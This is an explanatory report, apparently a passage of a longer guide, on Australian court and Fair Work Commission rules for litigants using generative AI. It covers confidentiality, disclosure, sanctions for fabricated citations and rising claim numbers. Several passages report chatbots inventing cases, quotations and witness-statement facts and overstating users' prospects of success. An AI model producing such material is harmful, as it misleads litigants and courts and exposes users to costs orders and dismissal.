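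### What people may type into a chatbot

A chatbot's provider may store what users type and use it to train later models. The rules on confidentiality therefore apply when somebody asks a chatbot a question, even before they file anything.

The most important restriction is that when a court process forces one side to hand over documents, the party who receives them may normally use them only for that case. Lawyers call this the implied undertaking, or the *Harman* undertaking. If Sterling Parts had disclosed its delivery schedules to Mr Ba under a court order, he could not have pasted them into a free chatbot and asked what they proved.

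In NSW and the FCFCOA, this ban covers any generative AI tool unless the user is satisfied that the information will stay in a controlled environment, that the supplier is bound to keep it confidential, that nobody will train a model on it, and that it will be used only for the case. A large law firm can negotiate a contract with those terms, but a person with a free account usually can't and should assume that the ban applies.

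Victoria distinguishes public AI tools from closed ones, which have controls that keep information from becoming public or being used to train the model. Users should not put confidential information into a public tool, and must read the contract or privacy settings before putting it into a closed one. The Federal Court adds that even a closed tool can cause a breach if somebody later uses its output for another purpose.

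It is a serious criminal offence to tell the public about a family law case in a way that identifies a party, a witness or a child. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia warns that information typed into a chatbot could become public. The court also forbids any use of AI that might endanger someone, such as entering a protected home address.

The Fair Work Commission tells parties not to give a public chatbot personal information about anyone else in the case. In its draft, the Commission gave examples that included a person's name, health and employment history, and a claim that they had misbehaved. This rule is the easiest to break by accident, because almost any honest account of a workplace dispute contains such information. The Commission suggested in the draft that parties leave out names and other identifying details. A worker can ask about "my manager", for example, and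 still get a useful answer.

Legal Aid NSW, in a guide for people running employment cases in court, tells them to use only an AI tool that protects confidential information and gives accurate, up-to-date answers. The advice on confidentiality is good, but no chatbot can guarantee accurate, up-to-date answers, which is why there are rules about checking them.

### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse worker without a lawyer says her employer dismissed her for asking about unpaid overtime. She gives her notes to a free chatbot, which drafts two documents.

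One is a submission that cites three cases. The first is real and relevant, the second is real but the quotation from it is made up, and the third does not exist. The other document is her witness statement about a meeting with her manager. The chatbot has added that he raised his voice, which she does not remember.

Some of the work is the same in every Australian court. She should look up all three cases on AustLII and read them. She must delete the third case, along with any argument that depends on it. She must replace the false quotation from the second case with the judge's real words, or drop that case if those words don't help her. She must also remove from the statement the detail that the manager raised his voice, even if it sounds like him.

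**Fair Work Commission.** Her submission and her statement must both say that she used AI and how. For the submission she might write, "ChatGPT drafted this from my notes and suggested the cases. I have checked that all details are correct and relevant." She would be wise to link to the two remaining cases. Because the chatbot wrote her statement and has already made up one fact, she should rewrite it in her own words, then declare that it comes from her own knowledge and is true to the best of that knowledge. If her notes named the manager, she has also given a public chatbot personal information about him, and should leave his name out next time.

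If the dispute does not settle and she goes to Division 2 of the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, she can file the corrected submission without mentioning AI. Her evidence will probably go into an affidavit, which must again be in her own words. She should keep a note of which chatbot she used and how she checked its output, in case the judge asks.

In the **Federal Court**, the submission also needs no disclosure unless the court asks for it. The statement probably does need one if she keeps any of the chatbot's draft, because a judge who knew that software had written her account of the meeting might give it less weight. A sentence at the start of the statement would be enough. If she had used the chatbot only to fix her spelling, it is hard to see how that could affect the evidence.

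**Supreme Court of Victoria.** A state court would not normally hear a general protections claim, but she could bring a claim about her employment contract there using much the same documents. She does not have to disclose at the outset that she used the chatbot. She must be able to identify the paragraphs it wrote and explain how she checked them, and "I asked Gemini" would not be an acceptable explanation. Her statement must be in her own words and reflect her own knowledge.

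**NSW Supreme Court.** She must state in the submission that its citations and references to evidence exist, are accurate and are relevant. She can't fix the witness statement by editing it, because a chatbot generated its content and she must state that no chatbot did. The safest course is to put the draft away and write a new statement from her original notes. If she had asked the chatbot only to arrange those notes by date, she could probably have used the result as a starting point.

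The corrected submission would therefore be acceptable in all five places with a sentence or two added. Most of the problems are with the witness statement, which would have been acceptable anywhere if she had written it herself from the beginning. Even then, the NSW court would want a line saying that AI had not generated it, and the Commission's forms would still include a question about AI.

### Should everyone have to disclose AI use?

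Courts overseas differ on whether people must disclose their use of AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission found that Canada's Federal Court and some American district courts require people to declare it when they file documents. Singapore, New Zealand and Illinois do not. Within Canada, disclosure is compulsory in the courts of Manitoba and Yukon but not in those of Alberta or Quebec.

Australian lawyers are divided too. In submissions that the commission summarises, the Law Society of South Australia supported mandatory disclosure and limits like those in NSW, while the Law Society of Western Australia opposed both and preferred general principles. The Law Council of Australia, which represents 16 law societies and bar associations, supported a Federal Court practice note in principle but had not settled on what the note should contain because its members disagreed. A year later, the Law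 Council again stressed AI's potential to improve access to justice and save money in its *Guidance Note* (2026), a submission on the Commission's draft.

Supporters can argue that disclosure warns the other side to look closely at the document. The Federal Court adds in its practice note that disclosure helps to prevent people being misled about how evidence was prepared and gives the court information for future reviews of its rules. Having to write "I have checked every case" may also make users notice any cases they haven't checked.

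One objection is that courts may soon learn little from disclosure, because readers will ignore a sentence that appears in almost every document. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia notes that AI is increasingly part of ordinary drafting, search and transcription software. Another objection is that a person who files unchecked cases may also overlook the disclosure rule, so the people who disclose are likely to be the careful ones. Honest users may also fear that a judge will think less of their work. The Commission has tried to address this fear by promising that disclosure will not change how it assesses a document's merits, provided the person has met its requirements.

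The Commission has reason to go further than the courts because many of its users have no lawyer with a professional duty to check documents, and because it attributes much of its rising workload to AI. But *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, points out that the guidance note deals with people who have already decided to apply. AI has its greatest influence earlier, when they are deciding whether they have a claim. Someone like Mr Deysel would see a disclosure form only after a chatbot had told him that he had a claim.

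The argument for disclosure seems stronger for evidence than for submissions. Anyone can check a citation without knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, but nobody can tell from reading a witness statement whether the witness or a machine chose the words. The Federal Court's rule best reflects this difference because it concentrates on evidence.

### Is the NSW approach too strict?

In December 2024, before the practice note took effect, Chief Justice Bell defended it to lawyers. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Not a substitute*, his main concern was to keep hallucinated references out of court, and he would not tolerate "inaccuracy, and dare I say laziness". That concern supports the rule on checking citations, but not necessarily the ban on AI in affidavits, which rarely cite cases.

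Michael Byrnes, the employment lawyer who commented on Mr Deysel's case, makes a better argument for the ban. In AHRI's *What do the FWC's suggested AI guidelines mean for businesses and HR?*, published by a professional body for human resources staff, he advises against using AI in witness statements at all. He says it puts a "machine gloss" on a person's voice and can distort what they experienced. For example, if the warehouse worker reads several times in her statement that her manager raised his voice, she may come to believe that she remembers it.

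A clear ban is also easier to follow than a duty to be cautious. Witnesses in NSW know not to ask a chatbot to edit a paragraph, but those in Victoria have to judge whether the edited version still reflects their own words.

A commentary on Mondaq (2024) argued that the first version of the note was too restrictive for a fast-changing technology and could leave gaps and discourage useful innovation. The court amended the note two months later after feedback from lawyers. The current text expressly allows the use of AI for chronologies, summaries of documents and draft submissions, so some of the early criticism is out of date.

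A harder objection is that the NSW note is unfair to people who can't afford a solicitor. Solicitors have long drafted affidavits for their clients, and a good one arranges the facts and removes the irrelevant parts. The note still allows this, but it doesn't let a person without a solicitor use a chatbot as a substitute. The two kinds of help are not equivalent, because a solicitor has professional duties and can ask the witness what really happened. Even so, someone who writes poorly may end up with a worse account of a true story. The Commission's rule, which lets AI edit the words but not supply the facts, is fairer to that person but harder to enforce, because usually only the witness has seen what the chatbot added.

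## What can a court do about false or useless AI material?

No Australian court has a fixed penalty for breaking its rules on AI. Judges use their existing powers, which range from brief criticism to a prison sentence for contempt. They have mostly been lenient with people who have no lawyer. Their harsher responses have usually followed something worse than a false citation, such as ignoring an order or a clear warning.

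### Criticism

Ms Costaras and her former partner, Mr May, jointly owned an investment property in Queensland. The $180,000 price had come from his bank account, but a trial judge gave her a third of the property. He appealed, asking for all of it or at least 95%. She defended the appeal without a lawyer, reading her argument from a screen.

Chief Justice Bell of the NSW Court of Appeal asked the litigant whether AI had prepared her script, and she agreed that it had helped. Much of it had nothing to do with the dispute. One case she cited concerned restrictions on land use, and another concerned confidential information. Her list of authorities also included a case that does not exist, with references to particular paragraphs.

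The Chief Justice told her that the script was not much use, but that this did not mean the court was against her. He wrote in his judgment that he made "no personal criticism" of her. She won because the trial judge had made no error, and Mr May had to pay her costs.

Chief Justice Bell was lenient with her, even though he wrote that all litigants must avoid misleading the court or their opponent. He also quoted a British judge's view that people without lawyers can reasonably be expected to learn the rules for any step they take, unless those rules are particularly obscure. The Federal Court of Australia now cites *May v Costaras* in its practice note on AI for the duty not to mislead.

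A month later the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia applied the same duty in *Helmold & Mariya (No 2)*. A father had appealed against parenting orders that a judge made after sending him out of the courtroom for repeated outbursts. Some of the cases cited in his AI-assisted documents could not be found, and others did not support his points. Three judges held that he had breached his duty but did not find that he meant to deceive. They dismissed the appeal because the trial judge had treated him fairly, and their orders imposed no separate penalty for the false cases.

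Even mild criticism can hurt a litigant's case. *Ethical and Professional Responsibility Considerations*, a chapter of an open textbook from CAUL OER Collective, quotes a tribunal's warning that made-up material may lead tribunal members to distrust a party's other submissions. This matters most to someone whose case depends on their own account.

### Disregarding the material

A judge can also ignore the false material and decide the case on what is left. In the Supreme Court of Queensland's *Mark Khoury v Nira Kooij* (2025), a brother and sister were fighting over their father's will. Mr Khoury, who had no lawyer, argued that his sister had to disclose all her legal costs before the case could continue. Several of the cases he cited did not exist, and a real High Court decision did not support the point he cited it for.

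Justice Martin assumed that a chatbot had invented the cases and misled Mr Khoury. He found no authority for the argument and dismissed the application. He also removed the false names and quotations from the published judgment, as the Federal Court had done in *Luck*, so that AI systems would not repeat them.

Mr Khoury still had to pay a $7,150 mediator's fee, but this was because he had refused to take part in a court-ordered mediation. He had refused because of the same mistaken belief about his sister's costs. If a chatbot encouraged that belief, it did him much more harm than the false citations, but the judge made no finding about that.

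### Refusing leave to file: *Barron v BT Funds Management*

Mr Barron was a mechanic at a car dealership in Cootamundra, NSW. He stopped work in March 2017 because, he says, workplace bullying had worsened his depression and anxiety. His superannuation fund included insurance for permanent disability and lost salary. When his claims failed, he sued the insurer, TAL, and the fund's trustee, BT Funds Management. He also sued the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, but that part of the case ended by consent.

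In *Barron v Australian Financial Complaints Authority (Strike Out)*, decided on 2 June 2026, Justice Stewart of the Federal Court of Australia struck out a 56-paragraph pleading but let Mr Barron ask for permission to file a better one. His proposed replacement had more than 400 paragraphs, and the first few pages were not properly numbered by paragraph. It referred to documents 112 times by the filenames on his own computer, which meant nothing to anyone else.

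Justice Stewart called the new pleading a good example of "AI slop", and asked an AI platform to define the term for his judgment. He accepted that people without lawyers can present their cases better with AI if they use it thoughtfully. But this document was likely to cause "prejudice, embarrassment or delay", and he refused on 28 August to let Mr Barron file it. (In this context, an embarrassing pleading is one so unclear that the other side cannot tell what it has to answer.)

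He then had to decide whether to end the case. The trustee asked him to dismiss the claim against it. TAL opposed any further attempt at a pleading but did not ask for dismissal, because it had not made a formal application and was concerned about procedural fairness.

The law gave some support to both outcomes. Courts allow amendments so they can decide the real dispute rather than punish people for mistakes, and they should end a case early only when the position is very clear. But repeated failure to produce a proper pleading can suggest that there is no case to plead. In *KTC v David*, another Federal Court judge dismissed claims on that basis after the plaintiff had failed twice, and an appeal court upheld his decision by two to one.

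Justice Stewart therefore looked for an arguable claim in the 400 paragraphs. On 1 January 2018, TAL's predecessor had taken over the policies from another insurer, AIA, and the terms had changed. Mr Barron had little chance of claiming under the new terms. To claim on the salary cover, he would have had to be unable to do at least two basic activities, such as washing or dressing, and the evidence showed that he could do them all. He had a remote chance of claiming under one part of the disability cover.

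The old terms might have been better for Mr Barron. TAL's predecessor had taken over by novation, which replaces one contract with another, and a new insurer would ordinarily take on the old one's liabilities. But Justice Stewart had neither the old policy wording nor the novation agreement. Mr Barron presumably did not have them either, and the judge thought it "regrettable" that neither TAL nor the trustee had produced them. Without them, he could not rule out a claim against TAL, and the claim against the trustee survived too because it depended on that one.

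Mr Barron's AI-written document contained a useful point, the allegation that his claim had been assessed under the wrong policy, but he could not support it. In about 16 paragraphs he relied on "continuation and automatic-transfer provisions" that he could not identify when the judge asked, and that may never have existed. The judge found a more plausible legal basis in the fact that the policies had been novated.

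Mr Ba lost his claim because he did not produce documents that he himself had listed, whereas the insurer and the trustee could be expected to have the documents missing in *Barron*.

Mr Barron has only won another chance to ask for permission to file a pleading. He can first formally demand the missing documents, though the judge saw no reason why TAL should not just hand them over. TAL has said it intends to apply for dismissal, and after *KTC*, another 400-paragraph pleading could well end the case. Neither respondent asked for costs, although both had sent barristers to argue about a document that should not have been written.

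### Refusing to let a director speak for his company

A company usually needs a solicitor to run a case in a superior court, but a judge can allow a director to speak for it. In *Geha Enterprises Pty Ltd v Deuteronomy 28 Investments Pty Ltd* (2026), Mr Mikhael, the sole director of Deuteronomy 28, asked the ACT Supreme Court for this permission. The company had acknowledged a debt of at least $2.1 million and repaid only part of it. Mr Mikhael had qualified as a lawyer in 2011 but had not held a practising certificate since 2012.

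He relied on three cases. One was real but irrelevant, and AI had made up the other two. Justice Muller was at first inclined to grant the request, because Mr Mikhael had legal qualifications and knew the company's affairs. After reflection he refused it and ordered the company to pay Geha's costs of the application.

The false cases were one of three reasons. The other two were that the dispute was fairly complex and that Mr Mikhael had provided no evidence that the company, which held at least six properties, could not afford a lawyer. The false cases also undermined his best argument, which was that his legal training set him apart. Justice Muller added that a lawyer with a practising certificate might have faced discipline for citing false cases, so the court had less protection against Mr Mikhael's mistakes.

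### Costs

In most civil cases the loser pays much of the winner's legal costs, as Mr May did. A court can also order a party to pay the costs of a single wasted step, or to pay costs on an "indemnity basis", which covers nearly everything the other side reasonably spent. So in ordinary litigation a court needs no special rule to make someone pay for the time an opponent spends looking for cases that don't exist.

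Employment claims are different because, under the Fair Work Act, each side generally pays its own costs, so that people can bring or defend claims without fear of a large bill. Section 570 applies this rule in the courts and section 611 in the Fair Work Commission. Both make an exception for cases brought vexatiously or without reasonable cause. Section 611 also covers an application that the person should have realised had no reasonable prospect of success. That test is objective, so the exception can apply even if a chatbot sounded confident about the application.

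The exception most relevant to AI is for an "unreasonable act or omission" that causes the other side expense. It appears in section 570 for court cases and in section 400A for unfair dismissal claims in the Commission. It can apply to a single bad step in a case. For example, Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court orders costs against applicant over unsuccessful recusal bid* (2026) reports that the Federal Court found an applicant's request for a judge to step aside to be an unreasonable act under the Fair Work Act. The report does not mention AI.

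#### Mr Khan and the $1,230 order

The clearest order against an AI user without a lawyer is in *Khan v Aldi*, decided in August 2026. Mr Khan learned at about 4 pm on 26 March that he was losing his job at the supermarket chain, and filed an unfair dismissal claim at 10:02 that night. He was three days short of the six months' service he needed.

In his AI-written submissions, Mr Khan argued about the date his dismissal took effect, but the legally relevant date was the one on which he received notice. On 31 July Deputy President Easton wrote to him twice in plain English to explain this, invited him to drop the case and warned him about costs. Mr Khan filed two more AI-written submissions with the same mistake. He gave up at the hearing on 5 August.

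HRD's *Worker who used AI in 'hopeless' claim ordered to pay* reports that the Deputy President took what he called the "very rare step" of ordering Mr Khan to pay Aldi $1,230. Regulations limit how much a party can recover, and the Deputy President was sure that Aldi had spent much more. He said the order was meant to deter other applicants as well as Mr Khan.

*What Khan v Aldi tells employment lawyers about AI legal research* gives the fullest account. Its author, Tiwari, works for a company that sells legal AI. She points out that the High Court cases Mr Khan cited were real and that some of his legal arguments were more or less correct, but he was answering the wrong question. Aldi's lawyers made the same mistake in their first submissions. Reading the Commission's first email to Mr Khan would have helped both sides, whereas checking the citations would not.

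#### Is unchecked AI material an unreasonable act?

Swaab thinks it is, at least when the person is also not fully candid about using AI. *Khan* supports a narrower rule. Deputy President Easton said that drafting with AI is "not, of itself, unreasonable", and accepted that Mr Khan had not known any better before 31 July. Aldi claimed only the costs it incurred after that date, so the Deputy President did not have to decide whether the earlier submissions were unreasonable.

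An employer must also show that the unreasonable act caused its costs. If a worker cites one case that doesn't exist in an otherwise arguable claim, the employer might recover the cost of looking for that case but not of defending the whole claim. The Commission's new disclosure rule may make costs orders easier to get, because a worker who has declared that the documents have been checked will find it harder to plead ignorance.

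Ashurst's *Costs orders as a shield* describes a more serious case, *Hoverd v M & J D Pty Ltd*. Mr Hoverd, who operated earthmoving equipment, used AI to "extract" the terms of his employment contract. The AI's version included fixed working hours that were not in the contract he had signed. He also relied on a clause that did not exist in the industry award, which sets minimum conditions. He kept to his story after a warning about false evidence, and admitted the truth about his contract only when reminded at the hearing that he was under oath.

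Deputy President Lake found "deliberate misrepresentation" and said he would "welcome a costs application" from the employer. Ashurst does not report whether the employer made one.

Ashurst also discusses a larger order, for $3,102, in the Fair Work Commission's *Candice O'Meley v Bara Barang Corporation Ltd* (2026). Ms O'Meley had worked for less than 12 months at a charity with 13 employees, and staff of such a small employer need 12 months' service before they can claim unfair dismissal. The charity's lawyer told her this and warned her about costs, but she did not withdraw. The decision mentions ChatGPT only in a footnote, as evidence that she could have dealt with her emails despite her health problems. She had to pay because she let a hopeless claim continue, so the order should not count as a penalty for using AI.

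Ashurst advises employers to point out the flaw in a claim early and warn of costs, as does Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026). An early warning also helps workers. Mr Khan could have withdrawn before he owed anything and had his application fee refunded.

### Dismissal and contempt

Dismissal is the most serious consequence a self-represented AI user has faced in these cases, and *Ba* is the main example. But there is little sign of courts dismissing an arguable claim only because AI wrote the documents. Mr Ba had disobeyed an order, and the appeals in *Helmold* and *Nikolaou* failed for other reasons. Dismissing a good claim because it cited one non-existent case would be hard to reconcile with Justice Stewart's caution in *Barron*.

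Contempt is more serious still. Judge Symons thought Mr Ba came close to it, but none of the cases here ended in a finding of contempt over AI material. Contempt is hard to prove because the standard is beyond reasonable doubt, and someone who honestly believed a chatbot has a much stronger defence than someone who forged a judgment.

A litigant is more likely to be held in contempt for disobeying a court order. The orders in *Khoury* included a warning that Mr Khoury could be punished for contempt if he did not pay the mediator's fee and arrange for his sister to recover an expert's fee from the estate. The warning was unrelated to his false citations.

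### What happens to lawyers

A court can also make lawyers pay costs out of their own pockets, discipline them, or refer them to their regulator.

In *Murray*, a Federal Court of Australia case, an inexperienced solicitor had to add footnotes to documents in a native title claim, in which Indigenous people seek recognition of their rights to land. She was working away from the office without the reports she needed to cite, so she searched Google Scholar and used the first result each time. An organisation that had to find the cited reports searched for a long time and concluded that most did not exist.

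Justice Murphy ordered the solicitor's firm to pay the other parties' resulting costs on an indemnity basis. He did not refer anyone to the regulator. The solicitor was junior and poorly supervised, the firm had acted as soon as it heard about the problem, and the apologies seemed genuine. He left her name out of his reasons and considered their publication a sufficient rebuke.

In *Re Walker*, the solicitor Ms Rizkallah, who was the principal of her firm, used two AI research tools to find cases for a will dispute. Justice Moore of the Supreme Court of Victoria could not find four of the cases and asked her for copies. She replied with a corrected name for one, but the case she sent was irrelevant. He accepted that her apology was genuine, but thought that sending an irrelevant case reduced the value of her acknowledgment that lawyers must read the cases they rely on.

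He decided to deal with her himself because the facts were clear and her client had dropped the argument that relied on the cases. He found unsatisfactory professional conduct and reprimanded her. He did not fine her, partly because she had apologised promptly and the judgment would name her.

Other judges have been stricter. Judge Gerrard of the Federal Circuit and Family Court ordered a Western Australian lawyer to pay $8,371.30 personally, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Legal principles are not slogans*. The lawyer, who had told the court he found the false cases through the internet, books and articles, also reimbursed his client in full and faced a disciplinary referral. In February 2026 the same judge referred the lawyers in *Pasuengos*, who had cited three imaginary cases, despite their apologies (Snatch (2026), in *Hallucinations*). In *Dayal*, a 2024 case that Justice Murphy discusses,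 the judge accepted a solicitor's apology as genuine but still thought a referral was in the public interest.

A prompt and honest apology therefore helps, but a lawyer cannot count on it to prevent a referral.

### Should people without lawyers get gentler treatment?

There are good reasons to be lenient with people who don't have lawyers. Lawyers are paid to check authorities and know where to look. Someone using a chatbot for the first time may not know that it can make up a case, and Chief Justice Bell accepted that people without lawyers may not know the rules on AI. A costs order may also hurt them more. For a store assistant like Mr Khan, $1,230 is probably about a week's full-time wages. And if people fear a large bill for any mistake, some with good claims will give up.

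But the other side's costs are the same whoever filed the document, and the other side is not always rich. Ms O'Meley's former employer, for example, was a small charity. People without lawyers also account for most of the known misuse of AI in Australian cases, so courts that punished only lawyers would leave most of it unpunished. No regulator can discipline Mr Khan, so costs orders are one of the few deterrents available.

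Judges' gentler tone can also make harsh results less obvious. Ms Rizkallah received a reprimand, but her client still had his case decided on its merits. Mr Ba received no fine or reprimand, but he lost his whole claim.

It is probably best for a court to be lenient until the person has had a clear warning, and then to expect much the same of them as of anyone else. It takes some legal knowledge to see that a citation looks wrong, but Mr Hoverd needed none to compare the AI's version of his contract with the one he had signed. The drawback is that opponents usually cannot recover what they spend before the warning. Warnings must also be clear to an ordinary person, as Deputy President Easton's apparently were.

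### Could the chatbot's maker be responsible?

None of the litigants in these cases appears to have sued the company behind the chatbot. The best-known Australian threat to sue such a company was for defamation, made against OpenAI in 2023 by Brian Hood, a Victorian mayor, after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal. He later dropped the matter.

Judge Symons wrote in *Ba* that an AI tool owes no duty to the court or to its user. She did not consider whether the tool's maker might be liable under consumer law or for negligence. As far as these cases show, that question is untested in Australia.

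A claim over bad legal advice would face practical problems even if the law allowed it. The user would have to prove a loss, and many of the users' original cases were hopeless from the start. Mr Deysel was already more than two years out of time when ChatGPT helped him apply. Mr Ba would have to show that his employment claim had been worth something, which no court has decided. Mr Khan's loss is easy to measure, at $1,230, but he incurred it after the Commission had twice told him that his argument was wrong.

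## How often does this happen, and has AI increased the number of claims?

Nobody knows how many Australian litigants use AI or how often it misleads them. The best national count covers only published decisions that mention AI. The Fair Work Commission has better evidence about its own users, and it attributes most of a 70% rise in its workload to AI. AI has probably caused a large part of that rise, but the evidence does not show how large.

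### The 87 cases

CFLP, the UNSW research centre, searched public websites and commercial legal databases for decisions published up to 30 September 2025. It counted a case if the official record noted confirmed or suspected use of generative AI to prepare material for the proceedings. It left out cases known only from news reports or commentary.

The search found 520 cases in ten jurisdictions. Of these, 87 were Australian, from 23 courts, tribunals and commissions. The apparent AI users were people without lawyers in 68 of the Australian cases (78%), lawyers in ten, and others, such as expert witnesses, in nine. About three-quarters of the Australian decisions came from the first nine months of 2025, and 5% from 2023.

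The count ends nine months before the July 2026 rulings. *Ba* and *Nikolaou* would meet the definition. *Lanmar* probably would not, because the directors used ChatGPT to deal with a colleague, not to prepare anything for a court.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher whose work CFLP acknowledges, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers a narrower subject than CFLP does, so their totals are not comparable. For example, it would exclude an AI-written submission that is far too long but cites only real law, which would belong in CFLP's data.

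The 78% figure doesn't show that people without lawyers are more careless with AI than lawyers. The cases cluster in lower courts and tribunals, where many people represent themselves anyway. Some lawyers' cases also never reach the published record. In October 2025 the South Australian Employment Tribunal announced that it had referred a lawyer to the regulator over fake cases, but CFLP could find no official case report.

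Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. The United States had 319 cases, but the public can read most documents filed in its federal courts, so researchers can find false citations that no judge mentioned. Australian court filings are often not public. Australia still came second, ahead of Canada with 57 and the United Kingdom with 31, despite having fewer people than either.

### What the count leaves out

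CFLP calls its data the "tip of the iceberg". Judges have little reason to mention AI that caused no trouble, so the count misses most competent use. It also misses errors that nobody noticed or that someone corrected before the hearing. Cases that settle usually produce no published decision.

These gaps make it impossible to calculate an error rate. Dividing 87 by the total number of cases Australian courts finalise each year, about 1.2 million not including tribunals, would not give one, because most of those cases produce no published reasons and nobody knows how many involved AI.

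Nor does a rising count prove that AI-assisted documents are getting worse. In this invented example, they get better:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted documents filed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share with a serious error | 10% | 5% |
| Documents with a serious error | 100 | 250 |
| Share of those errors mentioned in a published decision | 20% | 40% |
| Cases that researchers can count | 20 | 100 |

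The count rises fivefold even though the error rate halves. Most of the increase comes from wider use of AI, and the rest from judges learning what to look for. The courts and the other parties are still worse off in the second year, because they deal with 250 bad documents instead of 100.

The new court rules could reduce the number of recorded cases by preventing some errors, or increase it by giving judges a reason to ask about AI and record the answer.

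### The Fair Work Commission's workload

Until 2023 the Commission normally received just over 30,000 applications and other matters ("lodgements") a year, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. The number then rose quickly:

| Financial year | Lodgements | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | about 31,600 | – |
| 2023–24 | 40,190 | up 27% |
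| 2024–25 | 44,075 | up 10% |
| 2025–26 | 44,039 in ten months, a pace of about 53,000 a year | up about 20% at that pace |

*FWC saw 27% increase in lodgements in FY23–24* (Doraisamy, 2024) gives the figure for 2023–24, and the 27% rise implies the figure for the year before. The later figures are in the Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026). QLS Proctor's *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said its workload had grown by more than 70% in three years.

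Claims about dismissal make up much of the total. Between the June and December quarters of 2025, unfair dismissal claims rose by 11%, from 4,374 to 4,841. General protections claims over a dismissal rose by 31%, from 1,790 to 2,351.

The Commission is struggling to keep up. Emails in *FOI documents for release* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2026) show that the Commission was processing 57% of lodgements within three working days, against a target of 90%. At the end of January 2026, its members, who decide the cases, had 45% more matters on hand than a year earlier.

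### The survey of applicants

In February 2026 the Commission hired Pivot Management Consulting to study how parties use generative AI in unfair dismissal and general protections cases. Pivot surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents (mostly employers), interviewed 18 people, and held workshops with Commission staff, advice services and a small business group, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*.

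About 40% of the applicants had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case. Of these, about 77% had used ChatGPT and about 60% relied on free versions.

Pivot distinguished "GenAI-assisted" applicants, who check the output and ask the tool to argue against their case, from "GenAI-dependent" applicants, who tend to accept a confident answer. It found the dependent group was more likely to bring weak claims and to expect too much money. This does not prove that AI weakened their claims, because people with weak claims may be keener to believe an encouraging answer.

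If the 408 applicants were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. A larger uncertainty is whether people answered honestly. Pivot found that applicants were more willing to disclose AI use when they thought nobody would hold it against them, so the 40% figure may be too low.

Commission members reported signs of AI in 50% to 75% of the cases they had handled in the six months to March 2026. That range is not directly comparable with the survey because it includes cases where only the employer used AI. Members may also mistake stiff human prose for a chatbot's, or miss AI text that someone has edited well.

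Even at the lower figure, the national count captures little of the AI use. The Commission received about 7,200 dismissal claims in the last three months of 2025. If 40% of those applicants used AI, that is roughly 2,900 people in one tribunal in one quarter, compared with 87 recorded cases nationwide over almost three years.

### The Commission's case against AI

In February 2026 Justice Hatcher told Victorian barristers that "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the principal cause of the growth, iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports. A month later he was a little more cautious, writing in *President's statement* (Hatcher, 2026) that this "may reasonably be inferred".

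He relies mainly on three observations. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but they have not in the past few years. The change broadly coincided with the arrival of popular AI tools. The Commission has also found AI-generated language in many of the applications.

He also tried ChatGPT himself, telling it he had lost his job and giving it a few facts. In less than ten minutes, it produced an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement with a largely invented story. It suggested he could expect between $15,000 and $40,000, according to Dynamic Business.

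Pivot's report on the experiment, as Hall & Wilcox summarise it, describes three ways AI could increase claims. A chatbot can direct someone who is ineligible to claim unfair dismissal to a general protections claim instead. It also removes much of the effort that used to make people give up before applying, and it can make them too confident of winning.

The number of claims no longer follows the labour market as it used to, which is good evidence that something new happened but doesn't show what. The AI-generated language in the forms is weaker evidence than it seems that AI caused the increase, because many applicants might have applied anyway and written the form themselves.

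AI's share of the growth depends on how many applicants use it and how many of those would have applied anyway. Suppose the Commission used to receive 100 applications and now receives 170. If 40% of today's applicants use AI, that is 68 people. AI then accounts for nearly all of the 70 extra applications only if almost none of those people would have applied without it. If half of them would have applied anyway, AI accounts for 34 of the 70, or slightly under half. If 60% of applicants use AI and half of those would have applied anyway, it accounts for 51.

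The calculation is rough because it applies a survey of dismissal cases to the Commission's whole workload. It could also miss people who learned from a chatbot that they could claim but prepared the case without it. Still, AI's share of the growth depends heavily on how many users would not have claimed without AI, and a survey of who uses AI cannot measure that.

### Other explanations

The yearly figures link the growth to AI less clearly than the three-year total does. About 8,500 of the extra lodgements, or roughly 40% of the growth, came in 2023–24, when chatbots were weaker and presumably fewer people used them. Growth then slowed to 10% in 2024–25, while AI use was spreading. The acceleration in 2025–26 is easier to attribute to AI.

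HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* considers several other causes. The federal government has given the Commission new kinds of work since 2022, but Justice Hatcher says the growth has come from the Commission's traditional dismissal and general protections claims. The 2025 figures support him, though a breakdown of the early jump in 2023–24 would be a better test.

The fast growth in general protections claims could reflect the work of paid agents as well as chatbots. These agents represent workers for a fee and are not necessarily lawyers. Two-thirds of general protections claims came from workers who could not have claimed unfair dismissal, and HFW reports that agents are said to have encouraged such claims in the hope that employers would settle. But the Commission says a growing proportion of applicants have no representative of any kind, and that proportion should have fallen if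 agents were the main cause.

Applying is also cheap. The fee was $89.70 when HFW wrote in March 2026, the Commission can waive it for hardship, and losers seldom pay the other side's costs. These conditions existed before the rise, so they cannot explain it alone, but they may make AI's effect larger, because when a form costs little to lodge, the effort of writing it is one of the main deterrents.

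Some of the pressure on the Commission comes from a procedural requirement rather than the number of claims. Under a 2020 Federal Court decision, *Coles Supply Chain v Milford*, the Commission must hold a hearing before it can try to settle a general protections claim if the employer denies that it dismissed the worker. The Commission decided about 1,400 of these preliminary disputes between July 2023 and December 2025. According to *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026), a Bill introduced in June 2026 would remove the requirement. That would save time whether or not AI caused the growth in claims.

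Claims to the Commission have surged before without AI. It received many from workers dismissed over Covid vaccination, and its staff link spikes in 2020–21 and 2022–23 to the pandemic. Those spikes cannot explain the later growth. If anything, the extra claims in 2022–23 made that growth look smaller by raising the starting point.

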